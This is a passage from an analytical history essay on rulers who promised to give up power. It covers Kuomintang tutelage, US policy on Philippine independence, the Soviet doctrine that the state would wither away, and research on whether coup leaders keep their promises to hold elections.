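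Meanwhile, the party also let a smaller reform lapse. In early 1933 it had approved a law for a People's Political Council of 160 members, most of them elected by occupational groups, which would have debated budgets and treaties during tutelage. It shelved the council, saying that the full assembly would soon meet. The assembly did not meet, and China had no such council until 1938, when the government chose the members itself.

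The third official draft appeared on 5 May 1936. Under it, a president would command the armed forces and hold emergency powers that Linebarger judged greater than those in Germany's Weimar constitution. He would answer only to a congress that normally met for a month every three years. Under the election rules, citizens had to take an oath to register. Local headmen nominated ten candidates for each seat, and the government cut the list to three before anybody voted. In 1937 the party removed this vetting of candidates but added 240 seats for the government to fill. By 1940 Linebarger counted 1,681 planned members, of whom 481 were appointees or party officers who sat by right.

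Even if the handover had happened on time, it might not have transferred power. The Kuomintang controlled much of the assembly and had written the constitution the assembly would consider, so the party could expect to keep governing.

### How much the wars explain

The Kuomintang had real excuses for delay. It governed large parts of China only in name, fought rival generals in 1929 and 1930, and lost Manchuria in 1931. Under those conditions, it would have struggled to complete a census, let alone teach several hundred million people to use the referendum. Japanese pressure also blocked the 1936 elections in Hebei, Chahar, Beijing and Tianjin.

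But most of the country was not at war for most of that time. Liu Lihui (2005), a Taiwanese scholar sympathetic to the party, blames internal disorder and foreign invasion for its difficulties but still describes the troubles between 1928 and 1937 as confined to particular regions. A government that wanted self-rule could have begun in the quiet provinces. It had enough time and territory to bring at least some districts up to Sun's standard, but in 1932 the ministry responsible could not name one that had met it.

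The October 1936 postponement came nine months before the fighting near Beijing that began the wider war, so that fighting was not the reason for it. The party's standing committee resolved to set a new date once delegates from the whole country had been lawfully elected. This repeated the fault in Sun's 1924 text, because the places where Japan was blocking the vote could now hold up all the others. By the end of 1939, 25 of the 30 provinces and major cities had chosen their regional delegates. Under a rule like the one from 1918, the delegates from those 25 could have met and left seats empty for the rest.

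After 1937 the regime had a much better excuse for delay. Japan occupied the coast and bombed the wartime capital, Chongqing, and few governments hold founding elections in such conditions. Linebarger, writing in 1941, believed that without the invasion the regime stood a very good chance of becoming "a paternalistic oligarchy in democratic form". He meant this favourably, but it falls well short of what Sun had promised.

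In 1939 Chiang moved the condition for ending tutelage further off, then offered to waive it. In February he told the People's Political Council that China had to recover its lost territory and end domestic disorder "before we can have political tutelage", as though the tutelage announced in 1928 had yet to start. In September, under pressure from the same council, he said that the government might as well promulgate a constitution before the work of tutelage was complete. Linebarger reports that supporters of a constitution answered the claim that China was not ready by arguing that tutelage would never end if people read Sun mechanically.

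In the end the Kuomintang waived the conditions. An assembly met in Nanjing in November 1946, though the Communists boycotted it and many of its members had won their seats before the war. On Christmas Day it adopted a constitution that took effect a year later. No one had established that most provinces had met Sun's requirements, and civil war was spreading across the north. By most measures China was less ready than it had been in 1935, but the Kuomintang was now competing with the Communists for support at home and needed American aid. The elections of 1947 were poor and could not cover Communist territory, so they do not prove that an honest vote had been possible earlier, but they suggest that disorder stopped the party from acting only when it had little wish to act. In 1948 the party added the emergency provisions that let Chiang keep most of his old power.

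When the party introduced local elections in Taiwan soon after taking over the island, critics could object that Taiwan had skipped tutelage. An article on the government site Taiwan Today used Sun's checklist to answer that objection. It said Sun had only wanted certain conditions in place first, such as a census and a land survey, and that Taiwan qualified. Japanese colonial officials had carried out both decades earlier, for reasons unrelated to preparing Taiwan for Chinese democracy.

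### The Philippines under a condition and under a date

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and then fought a war against Filipinos who had already declared independence. Over the next half-century it promised to leave, first once a condition was met and later by a set date.

Congress set a condition for Philippine independence in the preamble to the Jones Act of 1916, which declared that the United States would recognise it "as soon as a stable government can be established therein". The act also gave Filipinos an elected legislature with two houses, while an American governor-general kept a veto. Senator James Clarke had proposed an amendment setting a deadline, which would have required independence within two to four years. It passed the Senate on the vice-president's casting vote, but the House of Representatives rejected it.

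Congress did not define a stable government or say who would recognise one. In December 1920 President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that the Filipinos had met the condition and that the United States now had a duty to keep its promise. The Republican-majority Congress did nothing. The next president, Warren Harding, sent General Leonard Wood and Cameron Forbes, a former governor-general of the islands, to investigate. They toured the provinces for several months in 1921. In their report they acknowledged that most Christian Filipinos wanted independence, but criticised the courts, the public finances and a government bank that had lost a lot of money. They recommended that American rule continue until Filipinos had mastered the powers they already had.

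Some of these criticisms were fair, as the bank had lost a great deal of money. But many independent countries had bad banks, and "stable" had come to mean something closer to "well run". Forbes had once governed the colony, and Wood became its governor-general that autumn. Within a year, two official judgements on the islands had reached opposite conclusions, and the one that favoured staying prevailed because staying required no further action. In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge vetoed a bill from the Philippine legislature that would have let Filipinos vote on whether they wanted independence.

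The Depression was the main reason American policy changed. Philippine sugar and coconut oil entered the United States duty-free, and American sugar beet growers, dairy farmers, cottonseed oil producers and investors in Cuban sugar wanted protection from them. A tariff was hard to justify while the islands were American territory. Trade unions and anti-Asian campaigners on the Pacific coast wanted to stop Filipino workers from coming, which was difficult while Filipinos were American nationals. All these groups could get what they wanted if the Philippines became a foreign country. Filipino leaders had been sending missions to Washington for years, and they now found allies in these groups, which cared little about Philippine freedom.

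Congress passed a first independence act in 1933 over President Herbert Hoover's veto. The Philippine legislature rejected it, partly because it would have let the United States keep military bases, and then accepted a revised version, the Tydings–McDuffie Act of 1934. The act provided for a Philippine constitution, an elected government with control over most domestic affairs, and a ten-year transition. The American president was to withdraw American sovereignty by proclamation on the first 4 July after the transition ended. The new government took office in November 1935, which put independence on 4 July 1946. The act gave the farm and labour lobbies what they wanted before then, by capping duty-free imports of sugar, coconut oil and rope during the transition and limiting Filipino immigration to 50 people a year.

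The date held despite several reasons to postpone it. In 1938 the American high commissioner in Manila, Paul McNutt, publicly urged his country to reconsider. Japan invaded in December 1941 and occupied the islands for three years, and the elected government went into exile. In 1944 Congress even authorised the president to bring the date forward. The battle to retake Manila in 1945 killed perhaps 100,000 civilians and left much of the city in ruins. By the spring of 1946 the Philippines could have been called unready for self-government as plausibly as any country, but the United States still left on the appointed day.

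The United States kept economic and military privileges in the Philippines after independence. A 1946 trade act required the Philippines to give Americans equal rights to exploit its natural resources and tied its currency to the dollar, and Congress made the larger payments for war damage conditional on Philippine acceptance. A 1947 agreement gave the United States military bases for 99 years. These terms were a heavy burden on a ruined country that had little choice but to accept them. But they did not let the United States overrule elected governments at will, and in 1991 the Philippine Senate refused to let the American bases stay.

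The date alone does not explain this. Powerful Americans wanted to be rid of the islands before Congress chose a date, and none of them would lose office or face a Filipino court at independence. The Kuomintang's leaders would have been giving up the government of their own country. If Congress had kept the Jones Act, the same interests could quite possibly have led it to find the Philippines "stable" under the old wording.

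Still, the 1934 Tydings–McDuffie Act made independence the default. Under the Jones Act, the United States could not leave until Congress passed a new law, whereas now Congress would have to pass one to stay, openly going against a promise that the Philippine legislature had formally accepted. When the Kuomintang's deadline passed at the end of 1935, the party's authority did not lapse and no other body took over. To end tutelage, the party still had to finish the constitution, run the elections and call the assembly, and its own committee could vote to postpone any of these steps.

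## The promise that the communist state would wither away

The Soviet Communist Party, on whose organisation the Kuomintang modelled its own in the 1920s, promised something more ambitious than an elected government. It taught that the state itself would eventually become unnecessary and disappear, along with its police, courts and army. During its rule from 1917 to 1991, the party twice announced that one of the conditions for the state's disappearance had been met, but both times it kept the state and its own monopoly of power.

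### From class rule to bookkeeping

The promise rests on a theory of the state that Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, set out in *Anti-Dühring* (1877–78). He argued that states exist because society has split into classes with opposed interests, and the class that owns the land and factories needs an armed force to hold the others down. The workers would seize this force and use it to take over the means of production in the name of society. Without private owners there would be no classes, and so nobody to hold down. State interference would then lapse in one area of life after another, until only an "administration of things" remained. Boer (2019), in *Marx's Ambivalence*, traces the phrase that the state "dies away", which English translators usually render as "withers away", to the third edition of *Anti-Dühring*.

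In *Woman and Socialism*, the German socialist leader August Bebel listed what would disappear along with the state, including ministers, parliaments, standing armies, police, courts, prison officials and tax collectors. His list is useful because anyone could check whether they still existed.

Engels's "administration of things" is harder to define. The phrase goes back to the French socialist Henri de Saint-Simon, and the American Marxist Hal Draper points out that early socialists like him planned thoroughly authoritarian societies while avoiding the word "state". Administering things can still be a way of governing people, because officials who allocate grain, for example, also decide who eats.

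Marx wrote in 1875 that during the transition from capitalism to communism, the state could only be "the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat", meaning the rule of the working class over the former owners. *Whither the State?*, a study of what Marx and Engels wrote on the subject, separates two ideas that readers often merge: a radical change in how the public takes part in government, which Marx and Engels thought a revolution could make at once, and a slow dissolution of the government's functions. Later Soviet doctrine kept the slow dissolution, but only the change in public participation would have given ordinary people an immediate hold on their rulers.

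Lenin described the process most fully in *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in August and September 1917 while hiding from Russia's Provisional Government. He argued that a majority would need little machinery to suppress a minority, and that capitalism had already made administration simple. In his account, the postal service, the railways and the big factories had trained and disciplined millions of workers, and supervision had been reduced to keeping records, doing arithmetic and issuing receipts, "which any literate person can perform". He concluded that armed workers could take over this work almost overnight, though engineers and other specialists would stay in their jobs and answer to the workers.

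Everyone would then work for a single national enterprise and learn to check its accounts. Cheating would become so hard to get away with that people would follow the basic rules out of habit, and nobody would need a state to enforce them. Some state would have to remain until goods were plentiful enough for people to take what they needed, because until then somebody would have to measure each person's work and pay.

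The weakest step in the argument is the idea that governing is mostly bookkeeping. A literate worker can check a warehouse ledger, but she can't use arithmetic to decide whether the country should build a railway or a hospital. People who disagree about that need a way to decide and a way to remove whoever decides badly.

Lenin admitted that he could not say when the state would wither away, leaving the question "quite open, because there is no material for answering" it. He also denied that any socialist had promised the final stage of communism, which he called a forecast. Yet he justified the dictatorship partly by the expectation that it would be temporary, so his party gained the main benefit of a promise without making a commitment it could break or setting a deadline.

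He also wrote of organising the "vanguard of the oppressed" as the ruling class. A vanguard party claims to rule for a class or people because it understands their interests better than they yet do. In Russia, such a party would also certify whether the conditions for the state to wither away had been met.

### Bakunin, Luxemburg and Kautsky

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had attacked this plan in *Statism and Anarchy* in 1873, long before anybody tried it. He asked whether all forty million Germans would be members of the government. If not, he wrote, a minority would rule, and workers who joined it would stop being workers and start looking down on the rest. He thought a dictatorship could have no aim except to perpetuate itself.

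Marx copied out passages from Bakunin's book and argued with them in his notes. He replied that a worker in office would remain a worker, just as a manufacturer does not stop being a capitalist when he joins the town council. But the manufacturer still owns his factory and earns money from it, while a worker who becomes a minister leaves the factory and gains a salary, subordinates and a reason to dread going back. Bakunin was less useful as a guide to an alternative than as a critic, since he himself had wanted a secret brotherhood to steer the revolution.

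In January 1918 the Bolsheviks, as Lenin's party was then called, closed down the Constituent Assembly after winning about a quarter of the votes in the election for it. Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born Marxist revolutionary in a German prison, admired the revolution but objected to the closure. In notes written within a year of the Bolsheviks taking power and published after her death, she argued that without general elections and a free press, public life would die out and only officials would remain active, leaving a dictatorship of a handful of politicians. Her objection applies directly to Lenin's account of how the state would wither away, because he expected people to learn to govern by taking part in government, and his party was removing their chances to do so.

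Karl Kautsky, the best-known theorist of German socialism, argued in *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1918) that Marx had used the title phrase to describe a situation in which a working-class majority held power through democracy, not a government's right to strip its opponents of their rights. Where one socialist party ruled by force, he argued, part of the working class was ruling the rest. Lenin called him a renegade and replied that the soviets, the elected workers' councils, were a million times more democratic than any capitalist republic. By then the Bolsheviks had expelled the main rival socialist parties from the soviets' central executive.

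### Stalin's stronger state

By 1930 the Soviet state was forcing millions of peasants into collective farms and was not shrinking. In June Stalin told the Sixteenth Party Congress that the party stood for the withering away of the state and also for "the mightiest and strongest state power that has ever existed". He said that building up the state would prepare the conditions for its disappearance. He admitted that this was contradictory, but said that the contradiction came from life itself and reflected Marx's dialectics. He did not explain how a stronger state would lead to its own disappearance, and observers had no way to tell whether the state's growth was a step toward that goal.

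Stalin (1934), in *Stalin's Report to the Seventeenth Congress*, argued that even the party's victories required more state authority, because they would make its class enemies more desperate. Soviet jurists adjusted their theories to fit. Rezunov (1934), in *Soviet State and Socialist Society*, offered a "new interpretation" of the conditions for withering away, and stressed how much Marx and Lenin had valued the state and law under socialism. Evgeny Pashukanis, the leading legal theorist, recanted his prediction that law would die out, but the police still shot him in 1937.

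At the end of 1936 the party declared that it had built socialism and that the exploiting classes were gone. By Engels's reasoning, the state should then have begun to wither away. Dmitry Manuilsky, an official who was drafting a new party programme in 1938, included a paraphrase of Engels's prediction. Stalin twice wrote "Ha-ha-ha" beside it, according to Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger in *Building communism by numbers*.

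Some party members asked why the party did not help the state to die away if there was nobody left to suppress. Stalin (1939) answered publicly that Engels had been right only if one ignored the outside world or assumed that socialism had won in most countries. He said Engels had not considered a single socialist country surrounded by capitalist states, which would need an army, "punitive organs" and an intelligence service. Stalin said the state would remain even under full communism unless the surrounding countries became socialist.

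The foreign danger was real. Germany invaded two years later, and some 27 million Soviet people died in the war. But Stalin used the danger to justify much more than an army. He claimed that the police were now directed against foreign enemies, after two years in which they had shot about 680,000 people, most of them Soviet citizens. He counted the victims as foreign spies, which let him present repression at home as national defence.

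Stalin had also made the withering away of the state depend on the end of capitalist encirclement. The Soviet people could in principle abolish classes by their own efforts, but they had no such power over capitalist countries like Germany and the United States. Twenty years later, in 1959, Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, told a party congress that capitalist encirclement no longer existed. This condition too had officially been met, but the state remained.

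### A date for communism

In its programme of October 1961, the party declared that the dictatorship of the proletariat was no longer needed and that the Soviet Union was now a "state of the whole people". Marx had ridiculed German socialists for wanting a "people's state", and Lenin had quoted the ridicule with approval. In their theory, a state is a tool for holding down a class, so a state that belongs to everybody has no purpose. Bakunin had asked why a true people's state would ever need to abolish itself.

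The Chinese Communists, by now rivals of Moscow, attacked the phrase in a polemic published in French as *Le pseudo-communisme de Khrouchtchev et les leçons historiques qu'il donne au monde* (1964). They called it a retreat that made communism impossible. They proposed continuing the dictatorship instead, possibly for centuries, so their alternative did not promise an earlier end.

Khrushchev's party did hand a few small tasks to the public. Volunteer patrols helped keep order, and "comrades' courts" of neighbours or workmates dealt with petty offences. New party rules required at least a quarter of the Central Committee to change at each regular election, but his successors dropped this requirement in 1966. The programme forecast that the party's own role would grow. Time's *Communists*, a report on it, noted that the programme no longer included one of the most radical aims of Lenin's time,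 turning the army into a people's militia.

The 1961 programme added a date to the promise. By 1980, the housing shortage would be over and communism would exist "in the main". Fokin and colleagues describe how about a hundred economists, philosophers and statisticians worked on the programme at a sanatorium outside Moscow. Khrushchev dictated 46 pages of changes. He warned against promises that "we will not be able to keep", then insisted on one of the boldest, that the country would overtake the United States in output per head by 1970. Nearly 44 million people attended meetings about the draft.

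The table compares some of the industrial goals with the results. The goals for 1970 come from Time's *Russia*, except the higher figure for oil, which comes from *New Five Year Plan Rejection of Khrushchev's Over-Ambitious Targets*, a 1966 newspaper report. Khrushchev presented the 1980 goals to the congress. The results come from Soviet statistics in the Soviet History Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000).

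| Annual output | 1970 goal | 1970 result | 1980 goal | 1980 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tonnes) | 145 | 116 | 250 | 148 |
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 950 | 741 | 2,700–3,000 | 1,294 |
| Oil (million tonnes) | 380–390 | 353 | 690–710 | 603 |

After Khrushchev's fall, the new leaders cut the 1970 goals to 124 million tonnes of steel, 840 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity and 355 million tonnes of oil. Output fell short of those too, though oil came very close. In 1980 the Soviet Union produced about 59 per cent of the steel Khrushchev had forecast and less than half of the electricity.

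Output still grew substantially. Electricity production more than quadrupled between 1960 and 1980, and the Soviet Union overtook the United States in total steel and oil production. But this growth did not bring abundance. In 1986 the party promised nearly every family a separate home by 2000, twenty years after the housing shortage was supposed to end.

Fokin and colleagues read the programme as a contract that bound the party, because it could not change a published timetable without admitting failure. They argue that the welfare targets constrained later reformers. That may well be right, but the party had promised to supply meat and living space. It had never agreed to give up power, whether or not it met those targets. Because the programme named no successor, no rival could claim that it was due to take over in 1980.

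The party gave up the date without announcing it. From 1967 its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, spoke of "developed socialism", a long stage before communism that the country had now reached. The party had declared new stages before. APuZ (1962), a West German journal, pointed out that it had begun the transition to communism in 1936, proclaimed it again in 1952 and moved on to a period of "full-scale construction" in 1959. As communism receded, the guarantee of the party's power became more explicit. The constitution of 1977 declared that developed socialism existed, and Article 6 made the party the "leading and guiding force of Soviet society".

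In February 1981, with the twenty years nearly up, Brezhnev proposed revising the programme. According to *Kremlin efficiency call*, a news report of his speech, he did not directly mention the pledges to overtake the West. The new version came out in 1986 and set no date for communism.

### Backwardness, war and the Yugoslav test

Defenders of the theory have a serious reply, which is that Marx and Engels expected revolution in rich industrial countries. It came instead in Russia, which was poor and mostly peasant, and which then suffered civil war, foreign intervention and famine. Leon Trotsky, writing in exile in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936), explained Soviet bureaucracy by scarcity. He argued that shortages make people queue, that long queues need a policeman to keep order, and that the policeman then decides who is served, beginning with himself. Luxemburg had argued in 1918 that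 war and isolation explained much of what the Bolsheviks were doing, and that the danger lay in turning emergency measures into a doctrine.

This explanation fits the early years better than the later ones. The party banned organised factions among its own members in March 1921, when it had largely won the civil war. By 1961 the Soviet Union was a literate, industrial country with nuclear weapons, and it had just put the first man into space. Scarcity and foreign danger remained but had eased a great deal since 1921, yet the party had not loosened its monopoly on power.

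The theory might still work in a rich country at peace. Czechoslovakia, an industrial country, came closest to testing this when its Communist leaders began to relax their control in 1968, but Soviet tanks ended the attempt within months. But the possibility offers little comfort to people living under a vanguard party in a poor or threatened country, which is where such parties usually came to power on their own.

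Yugoslavia is a better test, because its Communists won power largely by their own efforts and then broke with Moscow in 1948. Their leader, Josip Broz Tito, accused the Soviet Union of building up a bureaucracy when it should have been letting the state wither. In June 1950 a new law put state enterprises under councils elected by their workers. Over the following years the councils gained a say in wages, investment and the choice of managers. The party renamed itself the League of Communists in 1952 and said it would lead by persuasion.

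The Yugoslav reforms began while Soviet allies were blockading the country and a Soviet invasion looked possible. Stalin argued that a threatened socialist state had to strengthen its central powers, and the Yugoslavs did keep a large army and a harsh secret police. But they also gave up much of their central control over the economy, so foreign danger had not forced the Soviet party to keep all its powers.

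In late 1953 Milovan Djilas, one of Tito's closest colleagues, applied the theory to the party itself. He published a series of articles suggesting that the League of Communists should loosen into an association for debate and eventually wither away. In January 1954 the Central Committee stripped him of his posts, and he later spent years in prison. The League's 1958 programme said that its leading role would gradually disappear, but the League was to decide when.

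The councils gave Yugoslav workers more say in their factories than Soviet workers had, although the sociologist Josip Obradović, who studied council meetings, found that managers and specialists dominated the discussion. Yugoslavia was freer in other ways too, and from the 1960s most people could travel abroad. But while workers could reject a pay plan, they could not vote out the League, which wrote the laws on pay plans. After almost forty years of self-management, they had still not voted in a national election with competing parties. The League gave up its guaranteed role only at its congress of January 1990, as communist governments were falling across eastern Europe, and it broke apart at the same meeting.

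### How the Soviet monopoly ended

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, introduced partly competitive elections for a new parliament, the Congress of People's Deputies. When the elections were held in March 1989, dozens of senior party officials lost. The party leader in the Leningrad region had no opponent and lost anyway, because most voters crossed out his name. That summer a negotiated settlement in Poland produced a government under a non-communist prime minister, and by the end of the year the ruling parties of Hungary and Czechoslovakia had given up their guaranteed place in the constitution.

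In December 1989 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov asked the Congress to debate Article 6, but Gorbachev resisted and the deputies refused. Two months later a huge crowd marched through Moscow demanding repeal, and within days the party's Central Committee agreed to give way. On 14 March 1990 the Congress rewrote the article so that other parties could compete.

The theory had little to do with leaders' decisions to give up the party's monopoly on power. None of them claimed that the state was no longer needed. The law that changed Article 6 also created an executive presidency, which Gorbachev took up the next day, so in one respect the state was getting stronger. He needed a source of authority that party officials could not take away from him, and demonstrations and election results had already weakened the monopoly he was giving up.

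Marxist tradition may still have helped a little. In 1988 Gorbachev revived the language of 1917 about giving power to the soviets, which let loyal party members see contested elections as a return to Lenin. Marxist doctrine also gave the party a task rather than a permanent right to rule. By 1990 few people believed the party would finish that task, which weakened its claim to power in a way that would not have affected a hereditary king's.

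After hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, suspended the Communist Party there and banned it in November. The Soviet state ceased to exist the next month. Fifteen successor states replaced it, and all of them kept the ministers, police, courts and tax collectors on Bebel's list.

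## What military rulers promise and how often they hand over

The Soviet party named neither a successor nor an end date for its rule. Officers who seize power usually promise to hold an election and return to barracks, which is easier to check. Enough juntas have made this promise for researchers to count the results. The counts seem to conflict, largely because researchers use different sets of coups and define success differently.

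### Why officers promise to leave

A coup is illegal, so its leaders must quickly justify it in public. In *Coups, Justification, and Democracy*, Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka (2019) found public justifications for 99 of the 106 successful coups between 1975 and 2014. Officers rarely mentioned their own grievances. In Bangladesh in 1982, the army chief seized power after the president tried to limit the army's role, and in Sierra Leone in 1997, soldiers resented the president's favour towards a paramilitary force, but in public the plotters talked about democracy and corruption.

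A promise to leave soon also appeals to many citizens. In *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, Yekple and Mitkov (2026) report surveys in 39 countries by Afrobarometer, an African polling network, in which 66 per cent of people rejected military rule, yet 54 per cent would accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. In a later survey round in 22 countries, most people wanted any such intervention to be brief. An officer who promises a short stay can therefore draw support from people who would oppose him if he announced a long one.

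Foreign governments became a second audience for these promises in the 1990s, when the European Union and the United States began to tie aid to elections after coups. Major Daouda Malam Wanké, whose troops overthrew Niger's ruler in 1999, quickly assured the EU that he would hold elections and asked it for money. At the time, aid paid for about 80 per cent of the government's operating budget, according to *Electoral Reversals*.

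For *Our rule is only temporary* (2023), Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues built a dataset of what soldiers proclaimed after coups. They found that promises of temporary rule reduced protests against the new regime and hostile reactions abroad, but only after the Cold War. This makes sense if foreign governments cared more during the Cold War about which side a junta took than about when it would leave.

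A promise to hand over power can cause trouble for a ruler later, because his opponents can hold him to it. Sudan's new military leader pledged in 1985 to hand over to civilians by April 1986. Some in the government wanted to delay the election, but as protests grew, the junta held it on time. In Sierra Leone, Captain Valentine Strasser promised in 1992 to restore multiparty democracy and came under heavy criticism at home and abroad for moving slowly. His deputy overthrew him in January 1996, held the election within weeks and handed power to the winner.

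### Twelve promissory coups

Bermeo's supplement lists 35 coups against democracies between 1958 and 2014. A country counted as a democracy if it scored at least +6 on Polity IV, which rates regimes from −10 to +10. The supplement calls a coup promissory if its leaders promised elections on taking power. In six of the 14 Cold War coups without such a promise, the leaders announced a revolutionary remaking of society, and in the other eight they did not mention a future regime.

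Her article and its supplement give slightly different figures. The article puts the promissory share of coups at 35 per cent before 1990 and 85 per cent afterwards. For the earlier period, the supplement's text gives 7 of 21 coups and its table lists 8 of 22; both give 11 of 13 for the later period. The article also analyses twelve promissory coups between 1990 and 2012, but the table has eleven because it codes Fiji's 2000 coup as non-promissory. By every count, the share rose from about a third to more than four-fifths.

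Bermeo attributes the change largely to aid sanctions, which coup-makers hoped to escape or soften by promising elections. The table shows what followed the twelve coups in her article.

| Coup | Vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1991 | None under the junta | Foreign intervention restored the elected president in 1994 |
| Gambia, 1994 | 2001 | The coup leader |
| Lesotho, 1994 | 1998 | Opponents of the coup |
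| Niger, 1996 | 1999 | Opponents |
| Pakistan, 1999 | 2008 | Opponents |
| Fiji, 2000 | 2001 | The army's choice as interim prime minister |
| Thailand, 2006 | 2007 | Opponents |
| Fiji, 2006 | 2014 | The coup leader |
| Honduras, 2009 | 2009 | A party that had backed the coup |
| Madagascar, 2009 | 2013 | The coup leader's surrogate |
| Mali, 2012 | 2013 | A civilian whom the army favoured |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2012 | 2014 | Opponents |

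The coup side won six of these eleven elections. Excluding Honduras, where the deposed president organised a boycott, it won five of ten, matching Bermeo's figure of one half for acceptable elections. None of those victories had made a country freer than before its coup, though Bermeo thought it too early to judge Fiji's 2014 government.

Even the opponents' victories are little evidence that coup-makers keep their promises. In Niger, the opponents won in 1999 only after other soldiers had killed the leader of the 1996 coup. Lesotho is the one clear improvement. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, moved it from "Partly Free" to "Free" in 2003. But in Lesotho's coup, King Letsie III dismissed the elected government in August 1994 and reinstated it within about a month under pressure from neighbouring states. The better rating came years later, after another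 political crisis and a new electoral system.

Bermeo's results are bleak partly because she studied only coups against elected governments. Officers who have just overturned an election result may not want voters to repeat it. Her sample excludes Mali's 1991 coup against a one-party regime and Niger's 2010 coup, in which soldiers removed a president who had dissolved parliament and extended his own term. The soldiers in Niger called themselves the Supreme Council for the Restoration of Democracy, held elections within about a year and let an opposition leader take office. Both juntas kept their promises, so the failure rate among the twelve is not a fair estimate for military rulers in general.

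### Elections after coups, and new dictatorships

Marinov and Goemans (2014) are much more hopeful in *Coups and Democracy*, where they found that most successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, but most later ones led to competitive elections. The countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold them. *Electoral Reversals*, their earlier working paper, reports that competitive elections followed within five years after 25 per cent of the 167 coups between 1960 and 1990, and after 74 per cent of the 43 coups between 1991 and 2004.

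An election counted as competitive if the law allowed opposition and more than one party and the ruler's own office was at stake, even if the ruler won. The coup's leader was out of power after 76 per cent of the post-Cold War elections. If that rate held for the coups that led to elections within five years, a little over half of all coups in the period ended with an election and the leader out of power, though some of those leaders had arranged for a friend to win.

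In 2016 Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, in *Are coups good for democracy?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by looking only at coups against dictatorships. They left out coups against democracies because a country that returns to democracy after such a coup has gained nothing from it. During the Cold War, 56 per cent of the coups they studied set up a new dictatorship, and 14 per cent led to democracy within two years. From 1990 to 2015 a new dictatorship was still the most common outcome, at 50 per cent, but the share leading to democracy within two years rose to 40 per cent. In most of the remaining cases one member of the old regime replaced another.

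Derpanopoulos and colleagues also tested whether coups made democracy more likely, by comparing the years around a coup with other years of the same dictatorship. They found no statistically significant effect on democratisation and a clear increase in the chance of a new dictatorship. Miller, another political scientist, challenged their method. In their reply, they showed that the estimates change if the comparison includes other years in the same country, which may have had several dictatorships in succession. This isn't surprising, because there are few coups since 1990 to study.

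Both results can be true, because a junta that rules for four years and then holds an open election can be classed as a new dictatorship in one dataset and a success in the other. Nigeria's 1975 coup shows how the classifications can differ. Derpanopoulos and colleagues class it as a change of leader within the same regime, because one general replaced another. Under the five-year test, it counts as a coup that led to a competitive election, because Nigerians voted in 1979.

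A handover requires that the old rulers cannot overrule the winner, and neither test fits this. Under Marinov and Goemans's definition, a general could pass by winning a contested vote himself. Derpanopoulos and colleagues come closer by asking whether the country became a democracy, but they do not ask whether the officers had promised anything. Nobody has yet published a large count of military promises that classifies each one as kept, nominal, postponed or reversed.

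Estimates of how long soldiers stay vary for the same reason. Returning to civilian rule takes four years on average, according to Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories Following Military Coups d'Etat* (2025). In *Electoral Reversals*, an average of eight years passed between a coup and a competitive election, or the end of the data if none was held. Yekple and Mitkov cite a study by Powell and Hammou in which coup leaders between 2002 and 2020 held power for a median of only 22 days before transferring it. Hardly any country can organise an election in 22 days, so the figure makes sense only if the researchers counted it as a transfer when soldiers put a civilian in office, as they did in Honduras on the day of the coup.

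### Do promises make handovers more likely?

Nearly all the officers in Bermeo's post-Cold War cases promised elections. Her table has only two exceptions, too few to estimate the effect of a promise. In Fiji, a vote followed the 2000 coup by about sixteen months. In Thailand, the officers who took power in 2014 waited until 2019 to hold an election, and their leader stayed on as prime minister.

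A bigger sample would not solve the problem, because officers choose whether to promise. A junta that depends on foreign aid has more reason both to promise an election and to hold one, so promises and elections would go together even if the promise had no effect. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because a general who means to stay and expects resistance has a strong motive to promise to leave.

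The finding that promises dampen protest has a similar weakness. When soldiers remove a widely hated president, fewer people will protest, whatever the soldiers say, and the soldiers may readily promise an early election because they expect their side to win. Statistical controls can correct only for measured differences. The effect appears only after donors began to demand elections, which gives some support to the explanation in *Our rule is only temporary*, but the end of the Cold War also changed who launched coups.

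Marinov and Goemans explain that last point with a small model in *Electoral Reversals*. An officer is considering a coup that would succeed with probability α. If it does, he can either call an election or try to rule without one, which would work with probability β. Ruling successfully is worth 1 to him, and failure at either stage is worth 0. An elected government is worth *m* to him, depending on how far he shares the average voter's wishes, and the existing government is worth *q*. Once in power, he tries to stay if β is at least *m* and otherwise calls an election, so a successful coup is worth V, the larger of β and *m*. He attempts the coup only if α × V is at least *q*.

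In an example with invented numbers, two officers both have α = 0.5, *q* = 0.3 and β = 0.8, but the first values an elected government at 0.2 and the second at 0.7. Each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a coup, which is more than *q*, so both attempt one and stay in power if they succeed. Donors then threaten to withhold aid from any junta that refuses an election, and β falls to 0.3. The second officer still attempts a coup, because he expects 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 from it, but he now calls an election if he succeeds. The first officer would still rule without an election, but he now expects only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 from a coup, so he doesn't attempt one.

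Suppose two officers would each seize power and keep it, until donor pressure deters the first from attempting a coup and leads the second to hold elections after his. The share of successful coups that lead to elections rises from zero to 100 per cent, although only the second officer would treat power differently once he had it. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, argues that this happened on a large scale after the Soviet Union collapsed and its aid disappeared. Coups fell from about 5.4 a year in the working paper's first period to about 3.1 in its second. The rise from 25 to 74 per cent in the share of successful coups followed by elections therefore overstates how much donors changed the conduct of any given junta, though it may understate their effect on how people were governed, since some coups never took place.

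The rank of the plotters also matters. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, sorted 477 coups and coup attempts by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite, as defence ministers and junta members do. Coups by such insiders were more likely to succeed but rarely opened the way to democracy, because they mostly rearranged a ruling group that wanted to keep its position. Successful coups by outsiders, usually from the middle and lower ranks, could bring down the whole regime, leading sometimes to democracy and sometimes to another dictatorship. Rank is only a rough guide, since Sudan's leader in 1985 was the defence minister and still kept his promise to hand over power.

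### Burma's two handovers of power to the same general

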